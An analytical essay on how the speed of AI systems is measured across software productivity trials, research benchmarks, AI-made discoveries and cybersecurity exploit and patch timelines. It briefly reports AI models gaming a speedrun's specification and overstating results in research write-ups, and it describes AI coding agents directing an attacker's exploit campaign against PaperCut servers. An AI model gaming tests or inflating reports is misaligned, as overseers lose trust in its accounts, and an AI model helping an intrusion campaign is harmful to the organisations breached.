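The size of this bias is unclear. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data and estimated a 20% speedup, using assumptions chosen to give a high figure. This is more than the overall 6% in METR's data but far below the advantage that agents have when they work alone. A reanalysis can't recover the times of tasks that developers never submitted.

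Some developers also told METR that their active time was hard to report because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. Others said that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI, so the time saved on a fixed task may not reflect how much more valuable their work became. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, but warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

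### Counting review and rework

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could complete professional tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. The figure comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on real work from 44 occupations, including software development. But the advantage almost disappeared when the researchers counted the time an expert would spend checking the model's work and redoing it where necessary.

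On the 220 tasks in the public set, experts reported needing 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, which implies about 4.5 minutes per task. An expert then needed an average of 109 minutes to review the output. If the output isn't good enough, the expert does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the expert's time without AI, and w is the share of outputs that are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues used the model's win rate against human work for w, which was 39% for GPT-5. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

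A faster model would barely help. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the ratio would have risen only to 1.14. Even a model whose work was always good enough couldn't make the expert more than 3.7 times as fast, because reviewing the work would still take 109 minutes. Trying a model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if more than about 28% of its outputs are usable.

Experts can also ask the model to try again until they are satisfied. The expected time is then (M + R)/w, which is the restart formula with a review after every attempt. The last row of the table applies both formulas to figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), assuming the same task and review times as before.

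| Model | Win rate | Raw speed ratio | Ratio with one try | Ratio with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% (with ties) | over 11 | about 1.5 | about 2.0 |

Each model in the table has a smaller raw speed advantage than the one before it, yet saves the expert more time. GPT-5.2 took up to eight times as long per task as GPT-5, but its work was good enough far more often. GPT-4o has the largest raw speed advantage, but experts take longer with it than they do without AI.

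These ratios are rough. They may be too low because experts don't have to start from scratch after a disappointing output. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the human version. The ratios may be too high because GDPval provides complete written instructions, which someone at work would have to spend time writing. The calculation also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes, and about 3% of GPT-5's failures would have been catastrophic in real use. The ratios in the column for repeated tries are also too high if the model can't do some tasks at all.

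*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used recorded times for experts with and without AI on the same 220 tasks. It found that experts with AI took about 23% less time. The open-weight model GLM 5.2, working alone, took about 84% less time than the experts with AI on tasks where its work was at least as good as theirs. But it matched experts with AI only about half as often as it matched experts without AI.

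The sixfold speed advantage excludes the time needed to review the agent's work. The experts' recorded time includes checking their own work, but the agent's recorded time ends when its run does, before anyone has looked at the result. The study used an AI judge to decide which work was better, and that judge agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons.

### Why code output is a poor measure of speed

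Anthropic stated in a securities filing in October 2026 that daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. This figure measures the amount of code contributed per day and doesn't include when any task started or finished, so it doesn't show that a feature which took 45 days in 2024 now takes one.

Code output can rise without any feature being finished sooner. AI may write longer programs that do the same thing, or engineers may run many agents in parallel and build things they would previously have skipped. Some of the code may also need repairs later, which add more code. An increase of this size probably means that some work has become faster, but it can't show which work or by how much.

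In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the time they had forecast for the task, but they took 19% longer to finish. That works out to roughly 24% more code per hour worked, so a company that tracked only lines per hour would have recorded a productivity gain. Becker and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier field studies, which found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. To measure speed, a company would need to record when an engineer received each task, when the project accepted the result, and how much repair the code needed afterwards.

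## How fast are AI agents at research?

Research often has no single correct result that would mark the end of the task. A programmer can run tests to confirm that a bug is gone, but a researcher who has made a program 20% faster doesn't know whether 40% was possible. Evaluators can instead compare the quality of results after a fixed time, or measure how long each side takes to reach a target score.

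### Short and long time budgets

METR compared people and agents at fixed budgets in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks published in November 2024. In one task, the participant makes a program run faster on a graphics processor. In another, they use small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. Each task comes with a weak starting solution, which scores 0, and METR's own strong solution scores 1. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong one in 24%.

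The best agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. Which side scored higher depended on the budget.

| Total time per task | Higher score | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | agents | about 4 times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | experts | narrow |
| 32 hours | experts | about twice the agents' score |

The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is a ratio of scores, not of working speeds. The experts' scores were still low because they needed much of the first two hours to read the code and get an experiment running. METR found that agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so the agents had already tried many ideas by then.

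Additional time helped the agents less than the experts because the agents spent it on new attempts and kept the best result, which was the approach that worked best for them. With half-hour attempts, a budget of two hours allows 4 attempts, eight hours allows 16 and 32 hours allows 64. If the scores of independent attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 4 is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3. Each fourfold increase in time therefore adds less than the one before. An expert who spends eight hours on one solution can use early failures to choose later experiments. The experts' 32-hour result also came from picking the best of several attempts, but each of those attempts lasted a full working day.

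Experts overtook the 2024 agents at eight hours, but later models can do work that takes people longer than that. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in METR's collection that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them about research, and the model solved several that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to find the model's limit. The point where people overtake agents has probably moved well beyond eight hours, but these results don't show where it is now because they include pass rates without running times.

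Evaluators have also used "speedruns", contests to train a small AI model as quickly as possible. These measure the speed of the training program, not of the researcher who improves it. In one speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as they can. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a program that needs 3,290 steps, when the latest claimed record was 2,600. After about a day, GPT-5.5 had reached 3,234 steps, closing 8% of the gap. Another agent had reached 3,240 after 24 hours but closed 28% of the gap after 3.7 days. Most other agents in Prime Intellect's table did better than these two. The second agent's late progress is weak evidence that newer agents can make good use of long time budgets. Calculating a speed ratio between agents and people would also require knowing how many hours people had spent on the record.

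A speedrun score can improve without any progress in research. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single graphics processor. Claude Fable 5 did best at the contest and was also the most prone to specification gaming, or following the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. Someone therefore has to inspect the winning program before it can count as a solution.

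### Time to reach the same result

METR has measured how long people with AI help take to reach a target. Its note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data, run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

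Both groups used AI, so this number measures the advantage of one model over another, not of AI over unaided work. The speedup over unaided work would be this number multiplied by the effect of Opus 4.6 on people's speed. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's developers, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.5 times as fast.

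Many people refused to work without an AI in METR's second developer trial, which undermined the trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Giving everyone an AI avoids this problem.

The size of the speed-up also depends on how quickly people were still improving at the end. If the Opus 4.6 group had cut the script's running time by 48% after 4.4 hours and by 50% after eight, the Fable 5 group would need to be only two percentage points ahead at 4.4 hours to show a 1.8-fold speed-up. If the Opus 4.6 group had still been making large gains in its last few hours, the same speed-up would represent a much bigger lead. Readers therefore need the scores at each hour as well as the speed-up.

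The pilot counted only active human time. It excluded time when an AI model ran experiments while its user was away, so the saving in wall-clock time may be larger or smaller than the saving in human work. The pilot also covered just one task, which a computer can score by timing the script. The effect could be smaller for research with results that are harder to score.

### Why faster coding need not mean equally fast research

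Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for coding and five for everything else, such as choosing a question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes half a day and the whole project takes 5.5 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding were instant, the other five days would remain, so the project could be at most twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer speeds up only part of a program.

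A researcher with a fast coding agent may change the project, however. Instead of thinking for two days about which of twenty experiments is most promising, they may have the agent write all twenty and run them. Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, set out a formula in 2026 that allows for this kind of substitution:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher's uplift, the factor by which their total useful output grows. β is the share of their time they spent coding before they had AI, and g is how many times faster they code with AI. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work, while at high values of σ the two can largely replace each other. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their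 time in the most productive way.

Setting σ to 0 makes both exponents −1, which gives

U = 1 / (β/g + 1 − β)

This is Amdahl's law. With β = 0.5 and g = 10, it gives 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8, as in the ten-day project. At σ = 2, both exponents are 1, so U is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5. At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but as σ approaches 1, U approaches g^β.

| σ | Uplift if coding is 10 times as fast | Uplift if coding is 100 times as fast |
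|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

For someone waiting for one particular result, the first row is usually the right one, because a fixed project still needs experiments and interpretation however fast coding becomes. The lower rows describe researchers who produce more by working differently. At σ = 2 and g = 10, they would spend 91% of their time on coding. METR's May survey similarly distinguishes "speed", the difference in how long tasks take, from "value", which covers whatever the respondent's team or managers would find valuable.

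Nobody outside a company can easily observe g or σ, so Kwa worked backwards from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. With β = 0.5, this increase implies an uplift of 2.75 to 2.91 in Kwa's model for any σ from 0.5 to 2.

The range is narrow because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, and only a speed-up of about 23 times could explain so much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough. A strict bottleneck is impossible under these assumptions, because even instant coding could then at most double the amount of code.

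Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it. The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and a version of the model that separates routine code from high-stakes code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code may be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it may have very little value. The real increase would then be roughly 2.5-fold, and the uplift at σ = 1 would be about 1.6. The formula is a good guide to how bottlenecks work, but the accuracy of its estimate for a particular company depends on the quality of the company's data on what the code was worth.

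Experiments also need computing power, which a coding agent doesn't supply. Kwa cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress in AI research grows with uplift to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. By this estimate, if computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5.

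For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal company evidence. Newsroom America reports the assessment's finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR states that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check the factor of two as they can a published list of solve times.

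### Research tasks that people hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) presents data on what happens when the company's own researchers give work to agents, covering agent use, researchers' time, code and experiments. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents working without human help completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. According to the same report, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

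These pass rates put an upper limit on the time a researcher can save on a single task. Suppose the agent is instant, checking its work takes no time, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. The researcher still does 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks by hand, so they are at most about 1.9 times as fast. The same calculation gives a limit of 4.8 times for checks on training runs and 1.3 times for complex inference code. If reviewing a three-hour task takes 15 minutes, the 1.9 limit falls to 1.6.

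Researchers can still gain more than this overall, since they can do other work while the agent runs, and a failed attempt may contain useful parts. Some also run large numbers of agents, and Udinmwen reports that researchers' spending on them reached $23,000 a day. Running more agents raises throughput but doesn't necessarily produce any one answer faster.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If success depends more on the kind of task than on its length, an agent can complete some tasks that long and still fail at half of much shorter ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) acknowledges that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress slower than the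 growth in code and experiments, and that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Agents have been weakest at those judgments. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, however. METR calls Claude Opus 5.5's level on the design task "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

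A model that drafts fifty test designs in an hour saves no time if an expert reads and rejects all fifty. METR saw a similar weakness in Mythos 5, which chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) found the later Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but considered it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

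Epoch AI also tested whether agents could develop a new training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so anyone who treated the write-up as the finish would have recorded a time-to-solution for a problem that neither model had solved.

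Both attempts are censored if success means matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 15% of the distance, but it would not necessarily have finished in about seven times as long, since the remaining gain may depend on an idea that more experiments of the same kind would never produce. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Information about the human method was already available to them, so their results don't show how quickly they could have invented it.

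### Two discoveries with impressive times

On 16 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had solved an old puzzle in cryptography in under half an hour. Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a method of securing messages and digital signatures, rely on a few "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied these, without explanation, for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock, which makes a secret weakness much less plausible.

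The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier. Dividing three years by half an hour gives a speed ratio of more than 50,000, but this ratio has the same flaw as the solve times on Crucible, because people searched only now and then and their active time could be anywhere from days to months.

People had also been trying joke phrases, because an NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from one, and no amount of time spent on this would have produced the answer. The search can be quick once someone suspects that the seeds came from a generator that starts from the clock. If the clock counts seconds, a year contains only about 32 million starting values, and a computer can test each one by comparing the generator's output with the published seeds. Claude's advantage therefore came largely from pursuing the right idea, and an expert who had thought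 of it might have needed hours instead of years.

The result Claude reached in half an hour is well established, because Valsorda reproduced it, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). It is much less clear how often Claude would succeed on similar puzzles. Anthropic chose to announce a success, and an expected time would have to include the time Claude spent on similar puzzles it didn't solve. The case is strong evidence that a model can occasionally answer in minutes a question that people had left open for years, but we can't calculate a typical speed ratio from it.

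In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours (950 × 21), about as many hours as a person works in ten years at 2,000 hours a year.

Both figures are correct, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a biologist could have found the system in one working year of 2,000 hours. The agents together would then be about 95 times as fast by the clock, but each agent-hour would achieve only a tenth as much as an hour of the biologist's work. Searching a database is easy to divide among parallel copies, so the 21-hour figure depends heavily on how many agents Anthropic chose to run.

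The correct start time is also disputed. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to *The New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

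If people told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for, the 21 hours leave out the time those people needed to learn where to look. The end of the search is also uncertain, because the agents had found only a candidate by then, and the laboratory work to establish what the enzyme system does was still to come in early October.

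## How quickly are software flaws attacked and patched?

The best-known speed figures in computer security are also subject to disputes about when the clock started. Several security companies publish a "time to exploit", but they measure it between different events, and some of their results are negative. Readers often take the figure to be the time attackers need to turn a newly announced flaw into an attack.

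### One flaw, several clocks

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes a patch before telling the public. Attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A researcher discovers the flaw |
| 2 March | The researcher reports it privately to the maker |
| 12 March | An attacker, who found the flaw independently, finishes an exploit |
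| 13 March | The attacker uses it for the first time |
| 18 March | The maker finishes writing the patch |
| 20 March | The maker publishes the patch and discloses the flaw |
| 25 March | A US agency lists the flaw as exploited |
| 15 June | A typical user installs the patch |

An analyst could report at least four different intervals for this flaw. The exploit was ready 11 days after the researcher's discovery. The first attack came seven days before the patch, which counts as −7 days. The official listing came five days after disclosure, and the typical user installed the patch 87 days after its release. None of these is the attacker's time-to-solution, because only the attacker knows when the work began.

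### Attack times

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, measures the time from a patch's publication to the first observed attack (xm4ch1ne, 2026, *The find-fix asymmetry*). Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* starts at disclosure instead. The table shows both averages, with Flashpoint's yearly figures taken from Black Hat MEA's *From 745 days to 44*.

| Year | Average days from patch to first attack (Mandiant) | Average days from disclosure to first attack (Flashpoint) |
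|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 | not given |
| 2020 | 44 | 745 |
| 2021 | 32 | 518 |
| 2022 | 32 | 405 |
| 2023 | 5 | 296 |
| 2024 | −1 | 115 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 44 |

For 2020, the two averages differ by a factor of 17. The different starting points can't explain much of this gap, since software makers usually disclose a flaw and publish its patch at about the same time. More likely, the companies count different flaws, and Flashpoint's average includes more flaws that attackers first used years after disclosure.

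Those late attacks may also make Flashpoint's average seem to have fallen faster than it has. If its years refer to the date of disclosure, a flaw disclosed in June 2020 and first attacked in June 2023 counts as a three-year delay in the 2020 average. A flaw disclosed in June 2025 that attackers will first use in 2028 isn't in the data yet. The average for recent years would therefore be lower even if attackers had not become faster. Dropping censored attempts distorts solve times in the same way.

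Mandiant's average has a different weakness. It combines flaws that attackers used before the patch, which Google Threat Intelligence Group calls zero-days, with flaws they used only afterwards, so it can fall when the share of zero-days rises, even if nobody writes exploits any faster. Suppose that seven of ten exploited flaws are zero-days, each attacked 20 days before its patch, and that attackers first use the other three 30 days after the patch. The average is −5 days. With eight zero-days and two others, it is −10. Information Security Buzz reports that zero-days rose from 62% of exploited flaws in 2021 and 2022 to 70% in 2023, while the average time fell from 32 days to five.

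A more negative average doesn't always mean that attackers are faster, because for a zero-day the figure measures how long attackers used the flaw before the software's maker published a patch. If makers noticed these attacks and patched the flaws sooner, the average would rise towards zero.

Estimates of the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days also vary by source. According to GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero*, the company VulnCheck found that attackers had used 29% of the known exploited flaws of 2025 on or before the day of publication. Flashpoint classifies over 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years as "n-days", which are flaws that are public but still unpatched on some systems. By that definition, a zero-day can become an n-day once the software's maker discloses it, so Google could count a flaw as a zero-day while Flashpoint counts the same flaw as an n-day.

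Mandiant bases the metrics in its annual report on its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Its clients are organisations that discovered a serious intrusion and hired specialists, so the sample probably overrepresents skilled attackers. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* attributes the time-to-exploit series to Google Threat Intelligence Group, which also draws on public reports. The group warns that its zero-day data may be incomplete and that its numbers can change as past incidents come to light. If analysts later discover that spies were using a flaw months before its patch, the average for 2025 will become more negative.

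Microsoft's (2026) summary of its latest Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, gives a median of under 24 hours from "discovery in the wild" to weaponisation, meaning a working attack. A Microsoft executive gave the UN Security Council the same figure in November, but described the starting point only as the discovery of a weakness, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft executive says AI is shortening response time to attacks* (2026). The difference matters because security researchers often use "in the wild" for flaws that attackers are already using, which by definition have been weaponised. Microsoft's summary doesn't state how many flaws the median covers or how Microsoft chose them, so the figure is weaker evidence than its precision suggests.

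The same summary puts the time from disclosure to exploitation at single-digit days, which is easier to compare with the other series. Two more of its figures measure different intervals. A newly started container (a small self-contained server) receives its first exploit attempt after a median of 5.3 hours, but that attempt may use a flaw that is years old. One criminal group deployed ransomware as little as 24 hours after breaking in, an interval that begins when time to exploit ends.

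CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports that, in data from the security company Rapid7, the average time to exploit fell from 61 days to 28.5 between 2024 and 2025. Over the same year, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, fell from 8.5 days to five. This second figure would also fall if officials added flaws to the catalogue faster.

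In all of these sources, the time has shortened. But their averages for 2025 are −7, 28.5 and 44 days, depending on the definition, so a figure quoted without its definition could suggest either a crisis or a comfortable margin of about a month.

### Patch times

Patching is slower by every outside measurement. Moody's, in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), studied about 9,500 companies and public bodies whose debt it rates, using two years of scans of their internet-facing systems by its affiliate Bitsight. Half of the flaws in CISA's catalogue were still visible 87 days after first detection. The median was 59 days for flaws used in ransomware campaigns and 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation. CISA recommends fixing most of the flaws in its catalogue within 21 days.

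These figures describe organisations large enough to borrow on financial markets, and small businesses may patch faster or slower. The scans covered only about 35% of the catalogue and could not detect flaws inside a company's network. Moody's treated a flaw as closed if the scans had not detected it for 15 days, so moving a vulnerable server behind a firewall would count as fixing the flaw. This rule is reasonable for judging exposure to outsiders, but it makes patching look faster than it is.

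The 87 days also exclude any time before Bitsight first detects a flaw, and Bitsight often needs days or weeks to develop a way of detecting a new one. Moody's therefore considers its comparison with attack times very conservative.

Companies report fixing flaws much faster than Bitsight's data suggest. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 9% of organisations said they fix critical or high-severity flaws in production within 24 hours, and 74% said they take one to seven days. Both results could be accurate. A security team may fix the flaws on its list within a week while a forgotten server missing from that list stays visible to Bitsight for a year. Respondents may also have reported how long a repair takes once they decide to make it, or the time their policy allows.

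Moody's compares its 87 days with Flashpoint's 44-day average and concludes that organisations patch too slowly to outpace attackers. That is probably right, and Abbasi's *Analysis of one billion CISA KEV remediation records* reaches a similar conclusion from patching data at the security company Qualys. But the 44 days are the time to the first attack, which, like a first solve time in a CTF, reflects the fastest of many attackers and may involve only one victim. The 87 days describe a typical flaw at an ordinary organisation. The 43-day difference therefore isn't the time a typical company spends under attack. Somebody has a working exploit during that gap but may never use it against that company.

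The median also doesn't reflect the slowest repairs, which may matter most because an attacker needs only one way in. A company that fixes 99 servers in a day and overlooks the hundredth has a median of one day, but can still be breached through the server it missed. More than a quarter of the organisations had a known exploited flaw that stayed visible for over a year. Moody's found that sectors with more old unpatched flaws had more breaches, but found no clear relationship between a sector's average patching speed and its breaches.

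### The PaperCut campaign

Researchers have to infer most attack times from a patch date and the first sign of an attack. A campaign against PaperCut, which organisations use to manage printers, left a much more detailed record. PaperCut's maker published emergency patches for two flaws on 27 August 2026, when attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to SC Media. Four days later, another attacker began using AI agents to develop exploits for the same flaws. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with OpenAI's Codex as the scaffold.

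GreyNoise, which runs a worldwide network of sensors that attract attackers, reconstructed the timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker creates an empty workspace | 0 |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First break-in at a real organisation | 3 h 55 min |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network | 6 h 15 min |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass attack begins | 17 h 45 min |
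| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 systems breached | 32 h 27 min |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last break-in of the day, at least 440 systems in total | 49 h |

The attack went from an empty workspace to a real break-in in just under four hours. Few crimes have a time-to-solution with such a clear start and finish. The attacker was not a beginner, though. GreyNoise had seen the same internet address attacking other products since early July, and the attacker had a large collection of public hacking tools. The patches also helped, because one of the first steps was to compare the patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, which shows where the maker changed the code. Microsoft's security testers likewise call a patch a disclosure.

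A person also directed the work. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* draws on files that the attacker left exposed on a server. They include notes, apparently written by a coding agent, that describe material "requested by user" and a long scan that the user interrupted. GreyNoise's timeline also records a request, 80 minutes after the start, for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber found no evidence that an AI had discovered the flaws or run the campaign by itself. In its view, the agents helped mainly by reducing the human effort of writing tools, sorting failures and trying again.

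The most quoted figure from the campaign is that the attacker broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. This figure measures throughput, and only over a short burst. At that pace the attacker would have breached about 1,500 organisations in an hour, but it breached 78 in the first hour. Over the whole mass attack, the rate was about 14 systems an hour. The 26 seconds also exclude almost 18 hours of preparation, during which the agents wrote the tools and built the list of targets.

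Many attempts failed. Blackpoint Cyber found a record of 517 targets entering the main attack program on 1 September, and another from that day listing 291 failures by cause. If both describe the same run, attacks on 226 targets succeeded, close to the 223 that GreyNoise counted by that evening. The program could work on 200 targets at once and return failed ones to the queue for up to 100 rounds. When a batch failed because of a bug in the attacker's tools, someone or something corrected the code before the next round. The files don't show how many corrections a person made.

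Breaking into one server doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of the whole network. GreyNoise observed the attacker gaining full control, meaning administrator rights over the organisation's whole Windows network, at only 12 of the 395 victims it could identify (3%). When the attacker succeeded, this step took between five and 144 minutes. The attacker didn't immediately follow up every break-in, so it is unclear how many of the other victims resisted and how many the attacker never tried to take over.

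Ordinary security measures helped. A web firewall stopped the attack on at least one target, and security software on some machines blocked the attacker's tools. One of the three routes to full control depended on flaws from 2021 that the victims had not patched. Educational organisations owned 204 of the 440 breached systems. Moody's found that this sector patches more slowly than average, but GreyNoise thinks the concentration is mostly due to who buys PaperCut.

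Nobody timed a skilled human attacker on the same job, so we can't calculate how much faster the agents were. The nearest comparison is an earlier PaperCut flaw. PaperCut's maker released a patch in March 2023, and according to the FBI, attackers began using the flaw in mid-April. But those weeks are calendar time, not hours worked, and a competent person might have written the exploit in an afternoon. The 2026 attacker also waited four days after the patch before starting.

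Administrators had those four days to install the patch. An organisation that installed it by 30 August was safe from these exploits, however fast the agents worked the next day. Mandiant's measure would not be affected by the campaign at all, because other attackers had used the flaws before the patch came out and the time to exploit was already negative when the first agent started.

### The PHP leak

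In the PaperCut case, the agents started from a published patch. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, became public before patches were available. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) describes how security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models and reported them to PHP's developers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers with AI would be faster. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

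Five days after the PHP2Shell fixes, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The time to exploit was therefore five days or less if attacks on decoys count, but an analyst who counts only real victims might not yet have had a time to record.

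The absence of reported mass attacks is encouraging but has several possible explanations. Site owners may have patched unusually quickly because of the publicity. The exploits may have worked less reliably on real sites than on a decoy built to be vulnerable. Some victims may not have noticed the attacks. The restricted sites also show that limiting access can close the patch window before anyone installs a patch, although it shuts out ordinary visitors.

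### What a rumour gives away

Reporting a flaw privately works only if attackers don't learn where to look while the software's maker is writing the fix. Leaks without technical details used to be less dangerous, because an expert still needed days or weeks of reading code to find the flaw. But according to a finding from August 2026, a rumour that a flaw exists can be enough for an AI agent to find it.

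A rumour is valuable because it removes most of the wasted searching. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs an attacker $2,000 in agent time, and one program in fifty contains a serious flaw the agent can find. Searching at random costs $100,000 per flaw on average. If a rumour correctly identifies the flawed program, the cost falls to $2,000. The agent searches no faster than before, but it avoids an average of 49 failed searches, which saves time as well as money.

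A rumour can be enough for an agent to find a flaw, but it may not usually be, because some rumours are false and some flaws are too subtle for an agent to find even in the right program. Still, the finding weakens the case for a long secret fixing period. Makers often warn customers that a critical update is coming so that administrators can prepare, and attackers may now learn from such a warning which program to search. Sharing a draft patch with many partners also increases the chance of a leak. Shortening the secret period and sharing the draft with fewer partners reduce that risk but leave less time to test the patch, and administrators install patches more slowly if they expect them to cause problems.

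Secrecy about software flaws was imperfect even before AI agents. GreyNoise matched 33 flaws from 16 product families with earlier surges of suspicious internet traffic aimed at those products. Surges from many scattered sources came an average of 21.3 days before disclosure, and those concentrated in a few hosting companies came 7.5 days before. Some attackers may have known of the flaws in advance. However, the matched pairs don't show how many surges were unrelated to a new flaw, and some attackers scan popular products constantly.

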